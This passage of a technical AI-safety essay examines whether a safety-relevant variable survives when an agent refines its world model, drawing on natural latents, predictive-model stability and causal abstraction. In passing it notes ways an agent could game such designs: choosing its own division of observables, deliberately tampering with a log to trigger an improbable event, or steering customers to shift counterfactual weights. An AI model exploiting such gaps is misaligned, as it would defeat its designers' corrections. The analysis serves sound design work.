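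Predictive models are less stable, for a reason that is also relevant to Armstrong's random event. For example, one process might output fair coin flips forever, while a second does the same unless its first 20 flips are all 0, in which case it outputs 0 forever. The probability of any event differs between the two processes by at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. But the predictive model of the second process has a state, reached after those 20 zeros, in which the next output is certain, while the model of the first has only one state, in which both outputs are equally likely. Any approximate reduction between the models therefore has an error of at least 1/2, even if we replace 20 with a larger number.

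Armstrong's method has the AI plan for an improbable event, X = 0. Two world models can be almost indistinguishable by the ordinary measure and still disagree completely about what happens after such an event. The sealed device is similar, since its magnetic state and the log entry disagree only after something unusual happens. A refinement that leaves nearly all the agent's predictions unchanged could still change its answer to the one question the designers care about. This is another reason to follow Christiano's advice to condition on reasonably likely events.

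Cifuentes restores stability with a stricter measure, which compares the predictions of two interfaces after every possible history, however improbable. Both interfaces must also agree on which histories are possible. Suppose the largest difference, ε, is less than 1 and less than half the smallest difference between any two predictive states. Then every predictive model of one interface reduces to the smallest predictive model of the other with error at most ε. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two three-state processes follow the same rules but start with slightly different probabilities. The states differ by at least 1/6, so the theorem applies whenever ε is below 1/12.

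The stricter measure is the right one for safety, but it is hard to satisfy. Learners see few rare histories, so their data give them little reason to agree about what follows one. Agreement would have to come from something else, such as a shared preference for simple mechanisms that apply in both rare and common cases.

The theorems also hold the agent's actions and sensors fixed. A robot that acquires an infrared camera has new outputs and therefore a new interface, with its own smallest model. The theorems do not establish how the old smallest model relates to the new one, although better instruments are one of the main ways an agent refines its world model. This is a more precise version of Harwood's point about senses. Proving the commenter's reply, that capable agents end up with the same concepts whatever their senses, would require a theorem that compares different interfaces.

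Finally, even the smallest world model can allow a great many abstractions. The ε-transducer keeps every detail that affects any future observation, so for a realistic environment it would be enormous. Two agents that share it can translate any variable that depends on its state, but even the four-state model of the button machine has 2⁴ = 16 ways of assigning yes or no to its states. The theorems give no reason to prefer temperature, or any other summary people use, over the rest.

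## When a variable can be translated into any later model

Two agents can predict the same observations with different internal variables, as the one-coin and two-coin models do. Wentworth and Lorell give two conditions, mediation and redundancy, under which an agent's variable can be computed from the latent variables of any other model that makes the same predictions. If the variable V in a safety design meets these conditions, the persistence premise follows as a theorem, given assumptions about how the agent's predictions change when it refines its model.

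### Mediation and redundancy

Let O₁ and O₂ be two observables, such as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container, and let Λ be a latent variable in an agent's model.

- Mediation: O₁ and O₂ are independent once we know Λ. In symbols, P(O₁, O₂ | Λ) = P(O₁ | Λ) × P(O₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observable alone is enough to determine Λ. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(O₁) = f₂(O₂).

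A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of the gas comes very close to satisfying them, since either chunk gives a precise estimate of it and chaotic motion destroys almost every other connection between the chunks. The velocity of a single molecule in the first chunk is not redundant, because the second chunk gives no information about it. The complete state of the first chunk is not redundant either. It does mediate, because once we know it, the second chunk gives no further information about the first.

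Since real variables satisfy these conditions only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, or entropy, and an outcome we are sure of has none. To find the redundancy error, we calculate the average entropy of Λ that remains after seeing each observable on its own, and take the larger value. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's joint distribution and one in which the observables are independent given Λ. It equals the average number of bits we learn about one observable from the other when we already know Λ.

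Another example is a system with a fast part and a slow part. After enough time, the fast part no longer depends on its starting state, so only the slow part connects the system's earlier and later states, and we can determine the slow part from either state. Anything that lasts while its surroundings change quickly is therefore a candidate for a natural latent over time.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

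The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be a mediator between the observables O₁ and O₂, and let R be redundant, so that R = f₁(O₁) = f₂(O₂). Once we know M, O₁ and O₂ are independent, so f₁(O₁) and f₂(O₂) are independent too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if M determines the value of R, because otherwise learning that value would change its probability.

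In the approximate version, if M has mediation error m and R has redundancy error r, at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about R remain once we know M. The factor of two appears because R can have a separate error for each observable.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to O₁ and O₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between O₁ and O₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses.

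If Alice's latent is natural, she has the guarantee. Her latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so the central theorem applies.

Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates between O₁ and O₂ and is guaranteed to be a function of any mediating latent Bob might use, then it is natural. Bob can use O₁ itself as his latent, since any variable mediates between itself and another variable, so Alice's latent must be a function of O₁. He could also use O₂, so her latent must be a function of O₂ too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since we assumed that it mediates, it is natural. Without that assumption, Alice could satisfy the guarantee with a constant, which is a function of any variable.

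A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because it can be computed from any other mediator, and the largest redundant variable, because every other redundant variable is a function of it. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than as part of the theorem, that this is why many kinds of learner come to use natural latents. A system that must send what it knows about O₁ through a channel with limited capacity before predicting O₂ saves space by sending only the smallest mediator. A system that must still work when one of its inputs fails benefits from tracking whatever the inputs have in common.

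### Two batches of coin flips

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (batch O₁) and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips (batch O₂).

Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias is a mediator with no error. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second batch nearly does, because the two medians almost always match unless the bias is close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell sum over all 1,001² possible pairs of head counts and find that the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

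We can check this roughly by hand. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of 0.06, and the uncertainty in those cases is about one bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines the median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and tracking the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

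The median is not a natural latent. If most flips in the first batch were heads, the bias could still be 0.6 or 0.9, so the exact count of heads in one batch still helps to predict the count in the other. Yet any model that explains why the batches resemble each other will determine the median, even if its latent variables describe the coin's shape and weight. A variable only has to be redundant to carry over into another model, provided that the other model's latent variables satisfy mediation.

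### The refined model as a second agent

The theorem applies to refinement if we treat the agent's old model as Alice's and its refined model as Bob's. Suppose V is a variable in the old model with redundancy error r. Suppose also that the refined model assigns the same probabilities to O₁ and O₂ as the old model does, and that its latent variables explain the connection between O₁ and O₂ with mediation error m. Then the refined latents determine V to within m + 2r bits, however strange they are. The successor of V is the function of the refined latents that best predicts it.

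This partly solves de Blanc's temperature problem, in which the atoms that define temperature disappear from the agent's model. If O₁ and O₂ are thermometer readings from two parts of the room, the agent's earlier and later models can both predict them, and any theory that explains why the readings agree must contain what they have in common. Observables described as the positions of atoms would have disappeared along with the atoms, so the designers should choose observables that later models can still predict.

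Translating the original V directly into the latest model keeps errors from building up over many refinements. As long as the predictions about O₁ and O₂ have stayed the same, the theorem applies to the first and last models, however many models came between them. The error is at most m + 2r, where m belongs to the last model. If an agent instead translated V from each model into the next, losing 0.01 bits each time, the losses over 100 refinements could add up to one bit, enough to lose a yes-or-no variable completely. A designer should therefore keep the original V on record and translate it afresh after every refinement. This would stop an agent from moving V a long way through many small steps that each look harmless.

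The guarantee covers only what the observables have in common. In the machine with two buttons, let O₁ and O₂ be the digits that appear at the second and third presses. The digit on display is a natural latent over these, so the one-coin and two-coin models must both contain it, and they do. Neither observable reveals what the other button would have shown, so the theorem gives no reason to expect both models to contain that.

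A successor may also exist that nobody can find. A good cipher preserves all the information in a message, but nobody without the key can recover the message in a reasonable time. Critics of Wentworth's theory pointed out in 2023 that results stated in terms of information apply equally to a readable variable and an encrypted one. The refined latents could determine V through a function that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Because V is redundant, the designers can still estimate it from either observable, but then they are relying on a sensor, which the refined model was supposed to make unnecessary.

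### When the predictions change

Agents often refine their models to predict better, so it is a strong assumption that the predictions stay the same. Factorization transfer, a rule in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix, limits the error from a small change when the old model satisfies some pattern of independence exactly. If the divergence of the new distribution from the old is δ bits, the new distribution satisfies the same pattern with an error of at most δ.

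For example, let V be an exact natural latent in the old model, and define it in the new model by the same function of O₁. If the predictions about O₁ and O₂ change by 0.01 bits, V still mediates between them with an error of at most 0.01 bits. The redundancy also stays exact as long as δ is finite. The old model assigned probability 1 to f₁(O₁) = f₂(O₂), so a new model that assigned any positive probability to an exception would be infinitely far from it by this measure.

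Real variables are almost never exactly natural, and approximately natural ones can behave very differently from exactly natural ones. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same research programme, gives a counterexample with a communication line that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output equals the input, while another is almost certain that the line is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

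The two agents' predictions differ by only about 50 bits, the amount of evidence needed to convert one agent to the other's view, but their natural latents differ by a million bits. For the first agent, the message itself is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For the second, input and output have nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty, with a similarly tiny error.

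Fifty bits is a large change, but the same construction causes problems for much smaller ones. Suppose the first agent refines its model and raises the probability that the line is broken from 2⁻⁵⁰ to one in a thousand. By the usual formula, its predictions have moved by about 0.04 bits. But the output now leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the message on average, because one time in a thousand it reveals nothing about the million-bit message, so the message is no longer close to redundant. Factorization transfer doesn't contradict this, because it requires the old model to be exactly right about the pattern, and an agent that had been certain the line worked would have needed an infinite change to reach the new model.

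Yes-or-no variables are much safer in this respect because they carry at most one bit. If the line carries a single bit, the same rise in the chance of failure leaves only about 0.006 bits of uncertainty. Designers who want V to survive changes in the agent's predictions should therefore prefer variables with few values.

Some commenters on the post doubted that the sensitivity is a defect. One imagined two competing theories of how to predict brain activity, and a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between them. The paper contains few bits of information, but reading it should change which variables a researcher uses. Another suggested that an agent unsure which of two incompatible views is right would keep separate latents for each and assign each view a probability, as people seem to do, rather than look for a single latent for the blend. Both points seem right as accounts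 of good reasoning, but they don't help someone who has defined a counterfactual over V and needs it to still have a meaning after the other theory is accepted.

The same post describes one partial repair, which builds a natural latent by redrawing each observable at random given the others. For the two agents above, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the observables. The post proves a general bound of this kind, which gets worse as the number of observables grows.

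*A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers another repair, using a weighted mixture of several models. If a latent is approximately natural over the mixture and stays so when the weights change, it is approximately natural over every model in the mixture. A designer could use this to test V against a list of models that the agent might adopt. But the result doesn't cover a refinement missing from the list. De Blanc's plan to prepare a family of ontologies in advance had the same weakness.

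Another version of the theory covers agents that share data but not a probability distribution. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* introduces it with two idealised reasoners, a customer and a bartender, who agree on what counts as "one of those" drinks by pointing at a glass and at a picture on the menu. A Solomonoff inductor considers every computable explanation of its data and favours those with short programs. This version does not assume that the agents make equal predictions, but it does require them to have the same observations. An agent that refines its model after collecting new data does not fully meet that condition.

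### Who divides the world into observables

The theorem also assumes that both agents divide what they observe into the same O₁ and O₂. The same 2023 critics showed why this matters with an example of two particles on a line. Suppose both particles are on the same side of some point, either left or right. If O₁ and O₂ are the two positions, the side is redundant, because it can be determined from either position. But a physicist could describe the same pair equally well by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The side is then no longer redundant, because it can be determined from the centre of mass but not from the distance.

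Wentworth replied that the local and causal structure of our universe strongly favors one way of dividing it up. On this view, it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of patches of space that are far apart, and an agent's senses will not normally present them mixed. The agent can describe the inside of each patch however it likes without causing problems, because a reversible change of description within O₁ does not change O₁'s information about everything else.

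The critics were not convinced, because centres of mass and relative distances are reasonable variables even though they combine distant particles. They added that many overlapping local changes can add up to one that affects the whole system, so it is hard to permit only harmless changes. The critics seem to be right that physics does not pick out one division for every purpose. But locality does explain why agents with bodies and sensors would tend to start from similar divisions.

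For a variable to persist, the old and refined models must both recognise one pair of observables. This is a much weaker requirement than a division that every learner shares. The designers can choose the pair, such as the records of two instruments on opposite sides of a room. They should choose it before the agent has anything to gain from the choice, because an agent that can choose the division has some control over which variables qualify as natural.

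Another sceptic of the early theory complained that its theorems worked only with infinitely many variables, whereas concepts such as "window" have to work with finitely many windows. The 2025 theorems avoid this problem because they need only two observables. When there are many observables, grouping them into two batches usually helps, because the error bounds grow with the number of observables. For instance, 1,000 rolls of a loaded die work better as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observables.

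The same sceptic gave one of the clearest arguments for the naturalness of energy, which in a gas plays much the same role as temperature. To predict the velocity of one molecule after a long time, someone can either simulate the whole gas exactly or use the average energy per molecule and accept a spread of possible velocities. Short of an exact simulation, no further information narrows that spread, so even a superintelligence has to use energy or something equivalent.

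But the sceptic guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that which of them a mind attends to would depend on its architecture, training and objectives. This is consistent with the theorems, because different pairs of observables have different natural latents. It would weaken the case for convergence between minds more than the case for persistence, because a refined model that explains the connection between O₁ and O₂ determines V whether or not the agent attends to V.

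### Whether a natural latent exists

Even with an agreed division, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of O₁ always equals some function of O₂, and the observables are independent given the value of that function. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a post from June 2026, relates this to older work in information theory. Gács and Körner measured how much information two people can each compute from their own observable and be certain to agree on. Wyner measured the information in the simplest mediator. The mutual information, which is the number of bits that one observable reveals about the other, is at least the first quantity and at most the second. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

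Very little noise is enough to make the three quantities differ. If O₂ is a perfect copy of a fair bit O₁, all three are one bit. If an independent coin flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the observables still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the amount that both people can compute with certainty falls to zero, because every combination of values is possible. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information is 0.531 bits, and the simplest mediator needs 0.873 bits.

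Approximation is therefore unavoidable, and a July 2026 sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, calculates how small the errors can be when O₁ and O₂ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. It measures redundancy error as the information one observable still gives about the latent once we have seen the other, which is more lenient than Wentworth and Lorell's measure. By this measure, a latent that mediates exactly has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits, which is 0.46 bits at a correlation of 0.9 and approaches half a bit as the observables become nearly identical. If we also allow some mediation error and minimize the larger of the two errors, the larger error is still at least about a fifth of a bit for nearly identical observables.

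The loaded die shows why better agreement gives a larger error. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data on the die's bias. This halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however much data she started with. With more data, that half bit affects finer decimal places. For a gas, the corresponding error could be a millionth of a degree.

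Designers can avoid most of this floor by using a coarse variable. "Above 60 degrees" has almost no redundancy error unless the temperature is very close to 60, just as Carol's median is in doubt only when the coin is nearly fair. The coarse variable V no longer mediates, since it omits the exact temperature, but it doesn't have to mediate for the refined latents to determine it. However, V is no longer unique. Many coarse variables are redundant, and nothing in the environment favors a threshold of 60 over one of 61, so the designers have to specify the threshold themselves.

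*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) distinguishes the deterministic natural latents defined above from a looser, stochastic kind that is easier to test for in data. In a commenter's example, the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that the mirror and your skin are independent given the temperature, and that once you have looked at either one, looking at the other adds almost no information about the temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, but it is not redundant in the strict sense, because you still don't know what it is after looking at both. A deterministic natural latent would be something like whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

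The post offered a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw that nobody could repair. A year later, in August 2026, David Lorell used language models to produce a new, computer-checked proof and announced it in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a constant times the total error of any stochastic one.

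The constant in Lorell's first version was 1,771, and contributors soon reduced it to 96. With a constant of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that a deterministic latent exists with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly worthless for a yes-or-no variable. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is about 2. Proving this would lower the bound to about 0.02 bits.

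### Rare events

All these errors are averages over every case the model allows, so they can be small even if the translation fails completely in an improbable case. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss this limit, but it follows from their definition of error. Suppose the refined latents leave an average of e bits of uncertainty about V. An event with probability p contributes p times the average uncertainty inside it, and this contribution cannot exceed e. The average uncertainty inside the event is therefore at most e/p bits, and the theorem gives no better guarantee.

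Carol's coin comes close to this limit. Its average error is 0.058 bits, and the bias is within 0.03 of one half with probability 0.06, so the error in that event is at most about one bit. When this happens, the median of one batch is almost useless for guessing the median of the other. The million-bit line also reaches the limit. Its average error of a billionth of a bit comes almost entirely from an event with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, in which the error is a million bits.

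A yes-or-no variable never has more than one bit of uncertainty, so the bound is informative only when the event's probability p is greater than the average error e. With an average error of 0.12 bits and an event of probability one in a million, the bound is 120,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't constrain V inside the event. V could be a fair coin flip there under the refined model, and this would add only a millionth of a bit to the average error. To guarantee that no more than 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain inside such an event, the average error would have to be at most one ten-millionth of a bit.

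Similarly, if the refined model's predictions differ from the old ones by δ bits on average, they may differ by as much as δ/p bits within the event. Designers could require V to be redundant within the event as well as overall, but this would help only if the old and refined models agreed about the event. Conditioning on reasonably likely events is safer, as Christiano advised.

Armstrong's random event partly avoids this problem because it shares no causes with anything else. Suppose V describes something the random event does not affect, such as whether an operator pressed the button before the device revealed its result. If the random event is independent of V and the refined latents together, then conditioning on the improbable outcome does not change how well the latents determine V. The uncertainty stays at e bits even if the outcome has a probability of one in a million. The problem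 remains for variables that the random event does affect, such as whether the correction to the AI's goals took effect.

For the sealed device, however, the possible successors to "the recorded bit" differ only after something unusual, such as tampering with the log, so the average error hardly depends on which one the agent picks. Tampering may have had a probability of one in a million under the old predictions, but an agent that decides to intervene on the log can cause it at will.

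## Why shared variables can still give different counterfactuals

Suppose an agent's refined model still contains V, and the agent can compute V correctly in every actual case. To evaluate a counterfactual, the agent has to set V in its model to a value V didn't actually take. V leaves out details, so the agent also has to fill those in. Two agents can fill them in differently, so they may disagree about what would have happened even if their models share V and the outcome of interest, contrary to the transfer premise.

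### Total cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms, LDL and HDL. The medical consensus is that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes how researchers used to treat the total of the two as a cause of heart disease. They assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered the total. A higher total led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others.

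A diet can raise total cholesterol by raising either LDL or HDL. If we count only these two forms, a person with a total of 200 milligrams per decilitre could have 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, or 110 and 90. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no single effect on the heart.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, illustrate the problem with a small causal model. LDL and HDL cholesterol are each 0 (low) or 1 (high), and total cholesterol is their sum. An unhealthy diet makes both high and a healthy diet makes both low, except that each independently takes the opposite value 10% of the time. A person gets heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, and otherwise stays healthy, except that chance reverses the outcome in 10% of people. A total of 1 can mean high LDL alone, with a 0.9 risk of disease, or high HDL alone, with a 0.1 risk.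 A simpler model with only diet, total cholesterol and disease can assign only one risk to setting the total to 1, so it cannot match both cases.

The conflict is sharper for an individual. If a patient is healthy even though LDL and HDL are both high, making the total 2, we can infer that chance did not reverse this patient's outcome. If the total had been 1 because HDL was low, the patient would certainly have had heart disease. If it had been 1 because LDL was low, the patient would certainly have stayed healthy. Two agents can therefore have the same detailed model and still give opposite answers, because the question does not specify whether LDL or HDL should change. Models A and C of the medical treatment, by contrast, gave different answers because they had different mechanisms.

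### The abstract invariance condition

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that stands in for a more detailed one. A function τ maps each state of the detailed model to a state of the simpler one. It can merge several variables into one, and several values into one. For example, 100 people's votes on a law can become a single variable, the number of votes in favour, so every way of getting 60 votes becomes the value 60. Intervening in the detailed model and then applying τ to the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention in the simpler model.

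This works only if states that τ groups together have the same high-level effects. Xia and Bareinboim state this abstract invariance condition for any two states v₁ and v₂ of the detailed model with τ(v₁) = τ(v₂). For every setting of the background variables, each high-level variable must have the same value whether its mechanisms take their inputs from v₁ or v₂.

The words "for every setting of the background variables" matter for counterfactuals. Suppose a drug comes in two versions, each of which cures the half of patients that the other doesn't. Both have a recovery rate of 1/2, so "give the patient the drug" has a definite effect on the recovery rate. But a patient who took the first version and died would have recovered with the second. Counterfactual questions therefore require the two versions to have the same effect on each patient, even though equal recovery rates are enough for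 the interventional question.

Whether a variable satisfies the condition also depends on which effects we include. Total cholesterol satisfies it if the only effect we include is the reading on a machine that measures total cholesterol, but violates it if we include heart disease. Designers would therefore need to check V separately against each outcome in their counterfactual, which is hard because the true mechanisms are rarely available. Xia and Bareinboim observe that people who use abstractions generally assume the condition, and that any method of compressing data violates it when it discards information that matters downstream.

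If the condition does hold at each refinement, an agent could refine its model a hundred times without changing what it predicts from setting V. This follows from a proof by Rubenstein and colleagues that a chain of exact transformations is itself exact. They call a transformation exact if every permitted intervention in the detailed model corresponds to an intervention in the simple one and gives the same distribution of results. However, this definition compares only distributions after interventions, so the drug with two versions could satisfy it.

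Their definition also lists the interventions that each model permits, which is one way to remove the ambiguity. They note that someone could put out a light bulb by flipping the switch or by removing the bulb, and a model may permit only one of these. Similarly, if the only permitted way to set total cholesterol to 1 is to have high LDL and low HDL, the intervention has a single effect on heart disease. The designers would have to choose which combination to permit, because the total does not determine the LDL and HDL levels.

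### A natural latent with ambiguous interventions

Total cholesterol can be a natural latent, a variable that any later model with the same predictions must contain, despite these problems with interventions. Suppose two laboratories test a blood sample, and each reports only the total, without error. Either report alone determines the total, so the total is redundant. Once we know the total, neither report provides any information about the other, so the total also mediates between the reports.

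"Set the total to 1" is just as ambiguous when the total is a natural latent, because mediation and redundancy concern how the total relates to the two reports, not to heart disease. The persistence premise can therefore hold perfectly for a variable even when the transfer premise fails for it.

The problem would show up if both laboratories reported LDL and HDL separately, because the total would no longer mediate between their reports. In the small model, 18% of people have a total of 1, and half of them have high LDL while the other half have high HDL. When the total is 1, each report therefore still gives one bit of information about the other, so the mediation error is 0.18 bits. The natural latent over these assays is the pair of LDL and HDL levels, and setting the pair does have a definite effect on heart disease.

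A defender of natural abstractions can fairly object that the first pair of assays was a poor choice. Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of whatever is relevant far away, and LDL is relevant to the heart. On this view, the total was never a good abstraction of a person's cholesterol. This seems right, and it suggests that designers could test whether V mediates between the low-level details it summarises and the outcome they care about. The total fails this test because a person with a total of 1 has a risk of either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on those details.

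A variable that passes the test is more likely to give the same counterfactuals in different models, but it could still give different ones. The details could appear irrelevant because two influences happen to cancel out in the existing data. The data might also contain none of the combinations that an agent could bring about. And the test uses only probabilities, so it would not detect the problem with the drug that has two versions.

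V could pass this test and also be redundant over the same observables for only a few outcomes, since a person's heart disease doesn't reveal their cholesterol level. The designers would probably need two checks with different observables, one for whether V survives refinement and another for whether setting V has a definite effect.

### Temperature at equilibrium

Temperature is a much better variable for counterfactuals than total cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues use a heated gas to illustrate consistent models. We can predict its temperature and pressure directly, or work out how heating changes the motion of every molecule and calculate the temperature and pressure from that.

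The two calculations agree because a gas's behavior soon stops depending on how it was heated. Suppose we raise the temperature of a gas in a rigid, sealed flask from 300 to 350 kelvin. A flame, an electric coil and a fast stirrer would each at first set the molecules moving in a different pattern. Once the gas reaches equilibrium, nearly every arrangement of molecules with the same energy produces the same pressure and the same thermometer reading. Setting the temperature to 350 kelvin therefore has practically one effect, whichever arrangement an agent assumes.

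Before a gas reaches equilibrium, its average energy per molecule does not determine what a thermometer will show. If a flame has just heated the left side of the flask, the average may be the same as in a uniformly warm gas, but a thermometer on the left will show a higher temperature. Even at equilibrium there are a few exceptions, such as an arrangement in which all the molecules are about to rush into a corner. Ordinary heating essentially never produces these arrangements, and no realistic agent could position so many molecules on purpose.

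The two examples differ because collisions scramble the details that temperature omits, while nothing in the cholesterol model scrambles the split between LDL and HDL. A designer who wants the transfer premise to hold should look for variables whose omitted details disappear quickly. Many everyday variables are more like cholesterol, because how a variable reached its value keeps having effects.

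### A cheap insurance plan

One could keep the ambiguous variable and average over its possible meanings instead of looking for a better variable. Xia and Bareinboim illustrate this with two insurance companies that sell three plans. The company affects which plan a customer has, and the plan affects whether the insurer approves the customer's claim.

| | Good cheap plan | Bad cheap plan | Expensive plan |
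|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of customers at company A | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of customers at company B | 10% | 40% | 50% |

A data scientist who groups the plans into "cheap" and "expensive" might ask how giving someone a cheap plan affects the chance of approval. That chance is 0.9 for one cheap plan and 0.1 for the other, so the grouping violates the abstract invariance condition. At company A, four out of five cheap plans are good ones, so the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company B, the average is 0.26. If the companies have the same number of customers, the overall average is 0.5.

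Xia and Bareinboim build such averages into what they call a projected abstraction. The simple model keeps the variable "cheap or expensive" and moves the missing detail into a new background variable, which randomly determines which cheap plan a customer gets. Setting the plan to "cheap" then means drawing one of the cheap plans, with probabilities that match how often customers have each one, given the plan's other causes in the model (here, only the company).

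The simple model also needs a new arrow from company to approval. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. After the grouping, knowing that a plan is cheap doesn't identify the plan, and the company provides evidence about which one it is. Xia and Bareinboim tested whether such arrows matter using pictures of handwritten digits, which they reduced to a single variable for whether the picture was light or dark. A neural network built on the amended diagram got closer to the right probability with more data, while one built on the original diagram could not learn it.

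The construction provably gives a simple model that agrees with the detailed one on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question expressed in the simple model's variables, even for a variable that has no single effect. But it needs the complete detailed model as input. Someone without that model can still calculate some of the averages from data, if the data and the amended diagram are enough to determine them.

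The agreement also depends on reading "set the plan to cheap" as a random draw. An average of 0.5 is useful to a regulator considering all customers together, but it poorly describes what would have happened to any one customer, since no plan has a 0.5 chance of approval.

### Whether the averaging weights survive refinement

Averaging requires weights, and Xia and Bareinboim discuss several alternatives to weighting the cheap plans by frequency. "Cheap" could always mean the good plan. A claim could count as approved only if both cheap plans would lead to approval, or if at least one would. One could also use the cheap plan that the customer would have had anyway, but this gives no answer for customers who would have had the expensive plan, and usually nobody can observe which plan a person would have had. Xia and Bareinboim choose frequencies because these match what someone asking about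 cheap plans would probably mean. That is a sensible reason, but the choice is still a convention, and another agent could choose differently without being wrong about the world.

Even if all agents use frequencies, the weights can change while the plans stay the same. Suppose that company A grows from 50% to 70% of the market. The overall chance of approval under a cheap plan rises from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596. An AI that advises people on insurance could cause this by steering customers towards company A. It would then change the answer to a counterfactual without changing what any plan does or reinterpreting any word.

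Refinement can also change the weights, because they depend on which other variables the model contains. In a variation on the example, the two companies are equally large. Company A sells the good cheap plan to 80% of its customers, company B sells the bad cheap plan to 20% of its customers, and everyone else has the expensive plan. In a model that leaves out the companies, 80% of cheap plans are good, so giving everyone a cheap plan leads to an approval rate of 0.74. If the agent refines its model by adding the companies, customers of A would get the good plan and customers of B the bad one, so the approval rate falls to 0.5. Both models describe the plans and customers correctly and use the same rule for the weights.

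Xia and Bareinboim run into a related problem when they replace the company in the data with the hospital where each customer is registered. People choose a hospital that their insurer covers, so in the example you can tell the company from the hospital with certainty. But the hospital doesn't cause anyone to have a particular plan. If the weights depend only on the causes that the model includes, the answer is 0.5 for customers of either hospital, when it should still be 0.74 for one and 0.26 for the other. Xia and Bareinboim fix this by letting the weights also depend on hidden causes that the plan shares with other variables in the model. This gives the right numbers here, but which hidden causes are shared still depends on which variables the model includes.

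Designers could avoid much of this by fixing the weights before the agent has anything to gain from them. For example, they could define "cheap" as an equal chance of the two cheap plans on sale on a certain date. The agent could not change these weights by steering customers or adding a variable for the company. But it could still find that the good cheap plan has two versions, and the designers would not have specified how to divide that plan's half between them. If the versions have approval rates of 0.88 and 0.92, the answer can only vary between 0.49 and 0.51, but if the rates are 0.5 and 1, it can vary between 0.3 and 0.55. Fixed weights therefore help most when the designers already know nearly all the details that matter to the outcome.

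### Whether counterfactual probabilities have precise values

So far the ambiguity has come from details that a variable omits. Another problem remains even when everyone agrees on which intervention to make. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) discusses a long dispute about this problem between Judea Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid.

Pearl assumes that we can turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables that settle how each individual would respond to each treatment. The coin flip U2 does this in models A and C. With these variables, every counterfactual has a definite probability. Dawid objects that these variables often correspond to nothing in the world. He concludes that if no fact about a patient settles how they would have responded, the counterfactual is meaningless.

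Beckers agrees with Dawid that some probabilistic models have no realistic deterministic version, and argues that such models arise even in simple settings. But Beckers thinks counterfactuals in these models can still have probabilities. The model must be causally complete, meaning that it includes every cause of each of its variables, even causes that affect only one of them. In a complete model, the outcome a patient would have with the treatment is independent of the outcome they would have without it.

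We can apply this to the patient who took the treatment and died. Suppose that half of treated patients and half of untreated patients recover, and that no further fact about a patient affects recovery. The probability that this patient would have recovered without the treatment is then 1/2. Model A gives 0 and model C gives 1, because each adds a further fact about the patient and a rule for how that fact affects recovery.

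A precise value therefore depends on a complete model. Beckers notes that a model that omits relevant causes can only partly account for counterfactual probabilities. An agent that knows its model is incomplete should report a range, which in this example could be 0 to 1. If it later discovers that U2 is a real genetic trait, the probability can change from 1/2 to 0 or 1 even though every recovery rate stays the same. Two agents with the same variables may therefore disagree because one has found more causes.

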